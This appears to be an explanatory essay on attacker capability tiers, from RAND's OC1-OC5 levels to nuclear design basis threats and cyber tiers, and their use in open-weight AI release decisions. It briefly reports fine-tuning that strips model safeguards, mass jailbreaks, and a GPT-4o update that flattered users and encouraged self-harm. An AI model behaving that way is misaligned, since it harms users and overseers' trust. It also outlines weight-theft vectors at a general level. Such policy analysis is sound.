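# Attacker capability tiers and the decision to release AI model weights

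## What attacker tiers are and what they are asked to decide

An attacker tier is one grade on an ordered scale of possible attackers. People who plan the defence of a nuclear plant, a laboratory or a computer network cannot prepare separately for every possible enemy, so they sort enemies into a few grades by skill, staff, money, time and equipment, and decide which grade their defences must withstand. An amateur working alone is usually at the bottom and the intelligence service of a powerful state at the top. In AI security, for example, RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five tiers called operational capacity levels. AI developers and outside researchers now also use such tiers to judge whether a company can safely publish an AI model for anyone to download.

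### Model weights, open-weight release and closed access

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights set how the model prioritises different parts of its input, and so hold what it has learned.

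Model weights cost a great deal to produce but very little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Anyone who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure set before training) to use the model, and the weights may reveal the architecture.

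In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Under closed access, people use the model only through a service that the developer runs, monitors and can withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to a release of weights, training data and code together. Many models that the press calls "open source" are only open-weight, because the developer keeps back the data and the training code. The important step for attackers is the one that makes the weights downloadable, which changes three things.

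One question is who can use the model. A developer with a closed service can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but loses those controls once the weights are public. Licence terms still apply, but they are weak. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a lack of expertise and the price of computing can still prevent people from using a model that the law and the developer allow them to use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that this barrier is highest for the largest models, which take substantial hardware and skill to run and retrain.

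Releasing the weights also lets people remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards, such as filters that scan questions and answers, run outside the model, and anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Others are in the weights themselves. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove the refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

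Closed models' safeguards can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project that gathered over 60,000 successful attempts to make leading models break their developers' rules. But the developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. For open models, the most durable defence so far is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, since users cannot reactivate knowledge a model never learned. Casper and colleagues report, however, that this filtering reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies but did little in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

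Finally, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by Casper and colleagues' count, people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but copies on private machines will remain.

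Some developers take a middle course and release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how the developer of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, first gave access to vetted security partners, then offered a hosted service, and published the full weights after the safety tests. Staging gives a developer time to find problems before the weights are public, but it does not change the situation once they are.

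### Threat actors, uplift and marginal risk

A threat actor, or attacker, is a person or organisation that might deliberately cause harm, such as a gang that locks hospitals out of their computers and demands a ransom. Planners also use the term for people who have done no harm yet and may never do any.

An attacker tier groups threat actors of roughly similar means. For example, Tse and colleagues rank "ordinary users", who rely on ready-made tools, below "professional teams", which have the engineering capacity to fully retrain a model.

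Uplift is how much a model improves what an actor can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information make possible. If a library book and a dozen free models already explain a procedure as well as a new model does, releasing the new model adds almost no marginal risk.

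Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse, and the difference can change a release decision. In an invented example, an actor completes a harmful task 5 per cent of the time with an internet search, 20 per cent with the AI models already available, and 22 per cent with a model that a company is about to publish. The new model gives an uplift of 17 percentage points over the internet search, but its release adds only 2, because the actor could already gain the other 15 from existing models. The same data can therefore make the release look reckless or harmless, depending on which figure is reported. To estimate marginal risk from the 2-point increase, an analyst must also know how many such actors there are, how often they try and how much damage they do when they succeed.

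The baseline also changes over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the gap as several months. Each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the risk from several releases can add up even if each increase looks minor. If every release raised the total risk by 10 per cent over the one before, five releases would raise it by about 61 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues, who developed the marginal-risk approach for open models, found in 2024 that most studies of misuse did not measure against a clear baseline.

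### A tier is a rank

Tier numbers only rank attackers by capability, so it makes no sense to average them. A tier 4 attacker ranks above a tier 2 attacker but is not necessarily twice as dangerous, and the step from tier 1 to tier 2 is not necessarily as large as the step from tier 4 to tier 5.

Zhang's proposed scale for attackers' money shows how uneven tiers can be, because it gives the dollar limits of each grade. The lowest grade covers attackers with less than $1,000. The next runs from $1,000 to $50,000, a fiftyfold range; the third from $50,000 to $1 million, a twentyfold range; and the fourth from $1 million to $10 million. The top grade has no upper limit. Attackers with $49,000 and $51,000 fall into different grades, while attackers with $60,000 and $900,000 share one. Skill and organisation have no unit like the dollar, so the unevenness in their tiers is harder to see, but it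 is probably no smaller.

RAND says its five levels mark thresholds along a continuum of capability, and it does not claim to have found five distinct kinds of attacker. Zhang likewise describes his tiers for technical skill as "a heuristic rather than a rigid typology". Such tiers are good enough for many purposes, provided that nobody does arithmetic with the ranks.

### Dangerous in whose hands?

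Attacker tiers are meant to help identify, before a release, which actors it would newly empower, meaning they could do something harmful that they could not do before. A criminal group that already breaks into company networks, and would do it a little faster with the new model, would benefit but not be newly empowered. Such gains can still matter when many groups share them, but they require a different calculation.

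Whether a model is dangerous depends partly on who uses it. Suppose a model correctly explains why a difficult experiment with a harmful microbe keeps failing, and three people read the explanation. The first is a novice who has taken one biology course. The explanation may get him past a point where he would have given up, or it may be useless to him because he has no laboratory and has never done the work by hand. The second is an experienced microbiologist who would have found the fault herself within a week, so the explanation saves her up to a week. The third works in a state weapons laboratory and gains nothing, because a colleague there solved the problem years ago. The explanation is the same in all three cases, so an observer could not tell from the text alone which outcome to expect.

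Test scores also do not show how much a model would help a particular attacker. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Near-expert advice at any hour could help a novice a great deal, but it gives an expert roughly what a good colleague already offers. The test also cannot show whether a novice could act on the advice, because it measures the model's answers rather than anyone's lab work.

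Zhang makes the general point that the less an actor already knows, the more of the gap the model has to bridge, and the more the actor stands to gain. But he also argues that technically skilled actors can get past safeguards and extract value from a model's partial abilities where a less skilled user would get nothing. Because these two effects oppose each other, the largest gain need not go to the bottom tier or the top one. It may well go to people in the middle, who know enough to use the help but still need it. Identifying the tier that gains most requires evidence, and the answer can differ between biology and computer intrusion.

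This is why Zhang wants evaluators to name the actor before they run a test. If one company reports its model's marginal risk assuming the attacker is a student, and another assumes a trained team, their figures have different baselines and nobody can sensibly compare them.

### Protection and prediction

Tiers have two uses, and the first is to choose how strongly to protect something. A defender picks a tier, builds defences that should defeat an attacker of that tier, and can expect them to defeat most weaker attackers too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study on protecting the know-how behind AI models, covers what an organisation would probably need to secure a given secret against an adversary of a given capability. Those requirements do not depend on how likely an attack is, and the study leaves it to others to judge which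 adversaries will come and which secrets merit the expense. It suggests that a company might reasonably defend its weights against a stronger attacker than it would its research notes, if it thinks the weights are the likelier target.

Attacker tiers are also used to predict who will do harm, but they don't include the forecast this requires. To predict the effects of publishing a model, one has to ask whether actors in a given tier exist, whether they want to cause this kind of harm, whether they would use AI to do it, and whether they would succeed. An actor's resources help answer the last question but are only loosely related to the others.

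The worst-case attacker can also differ between protecting weights and releasing them. When the goal is protection, each higher tier is a more serious problem, because the strongest attacker is by definition the hardest to stop. But the strongest attacker may gain the least from a release, since a state with its own specialists can often already do what the model would help with. In that case, the worst case lies lower on the scale, and a planner used to focusing on the top tier will miss it.

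Release decisions nevertheless use tiers that were designed for protecting weights, not for predicting misuse. RAND built its levels to describe what it takes to keep weights from thieves. Its report excludes published models because there is no longer any value in securing particular copies once a model is public. The report says the choice to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access, which the levels do not determine. Zhang uses the same RAND definitions as one of four main sources for profiles of the people who might misuse an open model, and some developers' safety policies also use RAND's vocabulary.

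People deciding whether to release model weights understandably borrow attacker tiers that were written for protecting weights from theft. The definitions are public and fairly concrete, and a thief and a downloader both end up with the weights. The descriptions of skill, staff, money and time also transfer well enough, because a team has the same resources whether it steals a model or downloads one. But the tiers don't cover attackers' motives or how many attackers there are, because defenders didn't need that information to choose security measures.

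## Graded adversaries in nuclear security and cyber defence

Decades before AI companies had weights to protect, nuclear regulators described the attacker that a plant must be able to defeat. They call this description a design basis threat. A reactor's designers must show that it can survive an earthquake of a stated size, and its owner must likewise show that its security can defeat an adversary with stated capabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had a design basis threat in its regulations since 1979. American military advisers and a weapons laboratory later developed graded scales for attacks on computers.

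### From threat assessment to written adversary

In *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on how to produce a design basis threat. The first step is a national threat assessment, in which intelligence agencies, police, customs officers, the military and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about people who might steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. For each possible adversary they consider at least 20 attributes, including motive, willingness to die, numbers, weapons, funding, computer skills, knowledge of the site and the chance of help from an insider. They also consider credible abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, because defences built only against known threats may fail against later ones.

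Officials then screen the list and can drop adversaries who lack the means to cause unacceptable radiological harm, or who have the means but neither the motive nor the intention. The IAEA urges caution when dropping adversaries for lack of motive or intention, since evidence about motive is often thin. It also tells officials not to drop an adversary merely because a plant's present security would stop it, since the operator might later remove that security if the written description of the threat gave no reason to keep it.

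The remaining adversaries are grouped into a few types, such as terrorists or criminals. Each type must have a believable combination of attributes, rather than the size of one group, the weapons of another and the patience of a third.

In the next step, which depends less on intelligence, officials adjust the assumed adversary for policy reasons. Uncertainty about the data and concern for public confidence tend to raise its capabilities, while weighing costs against benefits can lower them. Officials then tailor the result to particular sites, take comments from the operators and agencies affected, and settle the final text. A design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about how much security a country will pay for, and reading it as a forecast of who will attack is likely to be a mistake.

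The finished description can be simple. The IAEA's model form has one column for armed adversaries and one for unarmed. For each, officials enter the number of people, "low" or "high" for funding, the kind of insider help, and yes or no for whether the adversaries are willing to kill and whether they are willing to die. Other rows cover tools, technical skills and the ability to tamper with suppliers.

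In the United States, federal regulation 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, describes the adversary. The text in force in July 2026, published in the online eCFR, describes two threats, sabotage and the theft of the most sensitive nuclear material, in almost the same words. The attackers are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and know the plant well enough to find the equipment that matters. They may attack as one group, several groups or separate individuals, with automatic weapons and explosives. An insider may give them information or join the attack. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, insider threats and cyber attacks.

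The public text of the rule does not specify the number of attackers. The IAEA advises states to protect their design basis threats as sensitive information, and an attacker who knew the number could bring more people. Some sites are also exempt from parts of the rule. For example, some operators that store spent fuel need not prepare for a bomb arriving by water.

### Who has to defend against it

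Each government also has to decide where a plant operator's responsibility ends. The IAEA recommends a threshold of capability, with the design basis threat set below it. The operator must defend against adversaries up to that level, and the state takes the main responsibility for stronger ones, though the operator may still help limit the damage. A power company therefore does not need to be able to repel a foreign army.

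The operator works out scenarios for the attackers it is responsible for stopping, including their routes, timing and chances of being detected. Suppose, hypothetically, that barriers hold the attackers for twelve minutes after the first alarm and armed guards need eight minutes to arrive, leaving four minutes to spare. If officials then revise the government's description of the adversary to include better tools, and the barriers would hold for only six minutes, the guards would arrive two minutes late. The revision therefore forces the operator to spend money on stronger barriers or on stationing its guards closer.

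For materials and sites that could do less harm, the regulator often writes a more general description of the threat, works out the security measures itself and gives operators a list to follow. It does not necessarily share the threat information with them.

### The same adversary at a different price

Governments revise these texts as threats and policies change. The IAEA's 2021 guide replaced *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat*, published in 2009. When planning the revision, the IAEA said it was needed partly because the documents behind the older guide did not address cyber threats. The US NRC tightened security through orders in April 2003, then added similar requirements to its general regulations in a rule called *Design Basis Threat*.

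In June, the NRC proposed a larger revision of the American rules, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which would keep the design basis threat as the benchmark for power reactors but change many of the surrounding requirements. It would drop the current minimum of ten armed responders per plant and let owners rely on local police, though they would need the NRC's prior approval to rely on outside forces alone. Reactors would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if their design prevented the adversary described in the design basis threat from causing a large radioactive release, even without action by guards or operators. Some spent-fuel stores would no longer have to prepare for the design basis threat.

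The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also changes rules on drug testing and fatigue, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. The package would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" as the standard of protection. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms were functionally equivalent.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects to most of this. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the group's nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, argues that the aim is to save owners money, and that local police have competing duties and too little training to replace a plant's own force. He also says that the rule would allow a larger release of radiation than occurred in the 1979 accident at Three Mile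 Island. The NRC replies in effect that existing reactors would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent serious damage to the core. Comments closed on 27 July 2026, and the executive order behind the proposal gives the NRC until late November 2026 to issue final rules.

Most of this dispute is about the defence rather than the attacker. Two people can accept the same written description of the adversary and still disagree about how reliable the defence must be, how much damage is tolerable and whether the police count as part of the defence. Choosing a tier narrows the range of possible budgets but does not determine the budget. Costs also affect the choice of tier, since the IAEA lets officials assume a less capable adversary when protection would cost society too much. An AI company that borrows a tier from a security standard may therefore also adopt a judgement about costs that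 somebody made for a different asset.

### Six tiers of cyber attacker

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* in 2013. The report grades cyber attackers into six tiers by what they can do to a system. Attackers in tiers I and II use known flaws. Those in tiers III and IV are better funded and can discover new flaws. Those in tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and years of work creating flaws in systems that would otherwise be well protected.

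As attackers become more capable, defence becomes more expensive and the owner controls less of it. For example, a hospital with a networked scanner can protect itself against an attacker who uses a known flaw by installing the manufacturer's update in time. If the attacker has discovered a new flaw, no update exists yet, so the hospital needs a way to notice the intrusion and keep working through it. If the attacker tampered with the scanner's software before the hospital bought it, the hospital has almost no chance of finding out, and probably only the manufacturer or a government can help.

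An owner with many systems can protect some against stronger attackers than others. Protecting only a few against the strongest attackers costs far less than protecting all of them. The Board wanted the US military to take a similar approach, according to *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense*, a report from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The forces would treat some segments differently from others so that key elements could survive a comprehensive cyber attack.

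The Board's scale links an attacker's ability to its budget, so a defender who knows roughly what an enemy can spend can guess which kinds of flaw to expect. AI could weaken that link. If a downloadable model could find new flaws for the price of renting some computers, an attacker with a tier I budget could do tier III work. The three kinds of attack would still be worth distinguishing, but an attacker's budget would be a much poorer guide to which kind a defender will face.

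### Sandia's matrix and the grading of commitment

Funding is also a poor guide to how long an attacker will keep trying. In *Categorizing Threat* (2007), Duggan, Thomas and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, built a scale that grades this separately. They explain that threats had become too numerous for defenders to list every known attacker and build against the most relevant. Most of the detail about the more serious threats was also secret, which made planning harder for the owners of power grids and other infrastructure. These owners can plan against a generic threat level even if nobody can tell them which group it describes.

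The matrix has a row for each threat level and seven columns. Three columns grade commitment and four grade resources. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of slides on testing defences by mock attack, gives these entries for level 1:

| Column | Entry for level 1 | What the column grades |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | High | How determined the attacker is |
| Stealth | High | How well the attacker can keep its work secret |
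| Time | Years to decades | How long it will spend on an operation |
| Technical personnel | Hundreds | How many skilled people it has |
| Cyber knowledge | High | Its expertise in attacking computers |
| Kinetic knowledge | High | Its expertise in physical attack |
| Access | High | Its ability to get inside a restricted system or site |

Level 1 is an organisation with hundreds of specialists that can work in secret for decades, attack both computers and buildings, and get inside well-guarded places. Few organisations other than the services of a major state fit that description. Level 1 is the strongest grade in this scheme, but tier I is the weakest on the Defense Science Board's scale, so readers need to know which scheme a number comes from.

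The row does not name a country or a type of group. Sandia's older models used labels such as "hackers", "organized crime" and "foreign intelligence", and listed insiders by job, such as network administrator. The newer ones use levels, because groups with the same label may differ widely in ability, as a clumsy criminal gang does from one that employs excellent programmers. Similarly, the IAEA allows labels for convenience but defines each type of adversary by its attributes.

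An attacker's commitment affects how much use they can make of an AI model. A group of five people with little money ranks low on staff and funds, but if its members are willing to spend ten years on a project, they have time to learn what a model can teach them and to recover from many failures. A scale based on money alone would rank them the same as five people with equally little money who will give up after a weekend. The commitment columns don't record what a group wants, and whether planners should also grade intent is a separate dispute.

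### When the asset is public

All of these schemes were made for defenders who hold something and can protect it. The defender or a regulator decides which tier of attacker to defend against, and that decision loosely guides spending. RAND's five levels for AI companies work in much the same way. Once a company publishes its weights, the defender, the budget and the chosen tier all change.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it has nothing left to guard and is no longer the defender. A nuclear plant can respond when a threat grows. The IAEA suggests reviewing written threat descriptions about every 12 to 18 months and preparing extra measures in advance for times of heightened danger. A developer has no such measures for copies on other people's machines. In nuclear terms, every tier of attacker is now beyond the developer's design basis, and defence falls to the owners of possible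 targets, such as hospitals and power companies, together with the state.

When a company publishes a model's weights, the responsibility for defence passes to others, and so does the cost. Suppose a company spends $5 million a year protecting its weights from capable criminals, then publishes them and saves the money. If the model makes lesser criminals more dangerous, and 1,000 hospitals each spend an extra $20,000 a year on defence as a result, the hospitals together pay $20 million a year. The numbers are invented, and a real release would also have benefits to set against the cost. But a nuclear plant's owner at least knows what protection costs from paying for it, while the company in this example never sees the hospitals' bills.

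A company could still use a tier as a condition for release, for instance by deciding not to publish any model that would newly empower attackers below that tier. It would have to test each tier separately, because the strongest attacker is not always the one who gains most from a release.

The methods for describing attackers carry over best to models whose weights have been released. Staff, skills, patience and inside help matter just as much when the attacker has downloaded a model. The IAEA's advice to ignore existing security when judging an adversary also applies. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so evaluators should judge what an attacker could do with the model without those safeguards.

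The IAEA also suggests that a state building a new plant may want to assume a stronger adversary than current evidence supports, because later upgrades are expensive. The case for caution is stronger for model weights, because a developer cannot make such upgrades after publishing them. But a developer that assumes too capable or too determined an attacker will withhold models that would have done little harm.

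## RAND's five operational capacity levels

RAND (2024) published its attacker tiers to give AI companies and governments shared terms for discussing threats. General computer security guidance had been moving away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That suits a firm whose security failures mostly hurt the firm itself. But two AI companies could both promise to keep their weights safe from serious criminals and mean very different things, and the public might suffer if either was wrong.

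### The definitions

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines the five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, by the people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and access behind a single attack.

| Level and title | People and skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
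| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, but no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals, or an insider with much less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million (much less for an insider) | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target; an insider has significant access to sensitive resources |
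| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in various fields, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise in such fields is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the same kinds of state resources |

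Each row describes roughly the most capable operation that the level covers. For example, an attack by one competent person with three weeks and $4,000 belongs to OC2.

If "several days" means one working week, "several weeks" means four weeks, "several months" means six months and "years" means three years, an OC1 attack takes one person-week and an OC2 attack takes four. An OC3 attack takes five person-years, about 65 times as much work as OC2. OC4 takes 20 times as much as OC3, and OC5 takes 30 times as much as OC4. The biggest jump is between OC2 and OC3, where the attacker changes from one person to a team.

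The budgets exclude much of what an attacker has already paid for. At OC4, $10 million shared among 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which in a rich country would cover their pay and little else, so they must already have most of their tools and networks. Nevo and colleagues warn that this makes the price of an attack a poor guide to what a state can do. An analyst might estimate that an unknown flaw in a web browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that uses the flaw in ten operations spends only $50,000 on each.

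The levels grade operations, so one organisation can work at several of them. A capable hacker group that tries the same attack on thousands of companies works at OC2 or below, but it may reach OC3 when it spends months on one victim. The top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Even a state with a serious hacking programme may not be able to afford OC5. Nevo and colleagues cite an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's spending on cyber operations, which is less than the maximum budget for a single OC5 operation. A company worried about a particular state should therefore consider both how capable the state is and how much it wants the company's weights.

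The levels' titles are only examples, and the definitions take precedence. A gang of two extortionists with $3,000 belongs to OC2 at most, even though the title of OC3 mentions cybercrime syndicates. If an attacker does not fit any level well, Nevo and colleagues suggest choosing the closest one and adjusting the defences for the difference.

### How experts scored the attacks

The RAND team interviewed experts to judge what attackers at each level could do. The number of experts is 32 in the team's description of its method but 31 in its conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats.

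The team used the interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, which are methods that could bring an attacker closer to stealing the weights. It sorted them into nine categories, which include stolen credentials, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence methods such as bribery. For each vector, the team looked for a successful real-world attack. When it found none, it kept the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought such attacks were likely to emerge, or if several of them knew of real cases that were not public.

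Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 at each level. A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. Experts gave estimates, commented on a draft and discussed the scores in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores are the team's judgement of where expert opinion centred. The team overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible at a level where attackers had already carried it out.

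The percentages refer to one operation against an average technology company with ordinary, widely available security. For vectors meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed the company had that defence. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, because a theft usually combines several vectors. Where a level includes different kinds of attacker, the score is for the kind most capable of that attack.

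The scores also reflect how willing the attacker is to use a method, given its cost and risk. "Military takeover", for example, scores only 2 at OC5. The most capable states have armies, so the low score probably reflects both the difficulty of the operation and their reluctance to use them this way. But the experts assumed the attacker wanted the weights, so the scores do not measure how many attackers would try to steal them.

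A count of the vectors that score above 1 shows how an attacker's options increase with each level:

| Level | Vectors scoring above 1, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 |
| OC2 | 15 |
| OC3 | 29 |
| OC4 | 37 |
| OC5 | 38 |

The biggest increase is again between OC2 and OC3. Bribery, for example, scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3. But some methods work well even for amateurs. Social engineering (deceiving employees into helping) scores 3 at OC1, so one person with $1,000 and a few days has roughly an even chance of making progress with it.

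### A worked example: planting an employee

One of the human intelligence vectors is "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets its own person a job at the company. It scores 1 at OC1 through OC3, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5.

The definitions suggest why the scores rise so late. An OC1 attacker has only a few days, too little time for most hiring processes. A criminal group at OC3 has several months and might get someone hired, but the new employee would need the right skills, a convincing background and enough time to gain useful access. An OC4 operation has a year, specialists in human intelligence and the legal cover of a state, and its chance of success is 40 to 60 per cent. OC5 attackers can wait years for the employee to be promoted, and their chance of success is over 80 per cent.

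A vector with a score of 1, which Nevo and colleagues describe as "likely infeasible", has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, which can still matter if enough attackers try. If 20 criminal groups each had an independent 10 per cent chance of planting an employee at an AI company, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A single OC5 operation has a chance in the same range. A company therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether to worry more about one powerful state or many weaker groups.

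Candidate placement is one of nine vectors that score 1 at the three lowest levels and more than 1 at OC5. The RAND report's text gives the number as eight, perhaps because it leaves out military takeover, the only one of the nine that also scores 1 at OC4.

### Security levels

RAND defines its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operations they can stop. SL1 can probably stop an OC1 operation, SL2 can probably stop most OC2 operations, and so on. The wording is weakest for SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

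The team also wrote a benchmark for each security level, listing measures that should roughly achieve it. It first put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector that the measure addresses. By this rule, measures aimed specifically at planted employees belong in SL4, whose benchmark adds an advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity. An SL3 company would still have some protection against planted employees, because it needs an insider-threat programme for disgruntled staff. The team then adjusted the benchmarks after consulting experts further, so they do not follow from the scores alone.

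SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice, applied more thoroughly at SL2. At SL3, a company lets fewer people use the weights, makes them work through restricted software, and has two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was impossible with existing technology, and suggested that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

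Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if somebody leaves a copy on a poorly protected server. For this reason, each benchmark includes everything required at the levels below it. Nevo and colleagues present the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not a compliance standard.

### RAND's caveats

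Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in money, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure. They use one anyway because companies need to know which defences to add first and which to add as their models become more capable. Each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can, by definition rather than as a finding about real attackers.

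OC3 fits this rule poorly because it includes criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. A senior researcher trying to steal the weights may have no budget, no accomplices and little hacking skill. Those limits would place her in OC1, but she has access to the weights, an advantage that would disappear if the company published them. RAND puts her in OC3 because robust protection against her costs about as much as protection against ten professional hackers, although the security measures only partly overlap. OC3 therefore groups attackers by the cost of stopping them, which is useful to a security manager but is a poor guide to what those attackers could do elsewhere.

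The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Their opinions also varied more on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence than on ordinary computer security. The OC4 and OC5 scores for planting an employee are therefore among the least certain in the table. A company's claim to have reached SL2 is easier to assess than a claim to have reached SL4, because experts broadly agree on what SL2 requires.

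Nevo and colleagues warn that the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. There may also be methods that only the attackers know about. Most of the analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. A company whose own government is willing to use its powers against it would have a much harder time protecting them.

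The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. The team marked seven vectors as likely to change quickly, including social engineering and all five that are specific to AI. If a cheap new tool makes an attack easier, OC1's score for that attack should rise even though the definition of OC1 stays the same, so companies that use the levels should update the scores.

### The extension to algorithmic insights

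In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge used to build and improve AI models. They kept the definitions of OC1 to OC5 word for word, renamed the original security levels "weight security levels" (WSL1 to WSL5), and added five "insight security levels" (ISL1 to ISL5). An ISL3 system must stop the same attackers as a WSL3 system, but it needs further measures because researchers carry insights in their heads and discuss them with colleagues, whereas a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers.

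The new report lists 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including leaks by former employees, attempts to draw out information in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the other 38 as inherited from the 2024 report, but the two lists do not match exactly. For instance, the new list omits password cracking and includes seduction.

The scoring method also changed. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person, and rated each vector as feasible or not. The researchers combined the ratings and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. A high score therefore reflects agreement that an attack is feasible, whereas in 2024 it meant that the attack would probably succeed. If 18 of the 20 experts believed that an attack had a 30 per cent chance of success and called it feasible, it would probably score 5 under the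 new system but only 2 under the old one.

This makes it hard to interpret one of the main findings, that several attacks are feasible even for OC1. One of these, attacking through software that a company gets from outside suppliers, scored 1 at OC1 in 2024. Amateurs may have become more capable since then, or insights may be easier to steal this way than weights. The experts may also have called an attack feasible even if an amateur would rarely succeed at it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the finding mainly to human error and poor procedures at the companies, which even an unskilled attacker can exploit.

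The main defence is to divide the knowledge among separate groups of staff. At ISL4, an employee planted by a state should be able to reach only one area of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that such employees are hard to detect. At ISL5 they add vetting similar to a government security clearance, which they consider a more direct but still imperfect defence. ISL5 also bans remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of such measures outweigh the harm to research.

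The operational capacity levels grade the resources needed to steal research insights or model weights, but a thief may need quite different resources to benefit from the theft. An amateur who overhears a new training method at a party cannot do much with it without computing power, data and skilled engineers, though he could sell it to someone who has them. Stolen weights are easier to use because the thief can run the model without further research.

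## Whether open release gives the model to every tier at once

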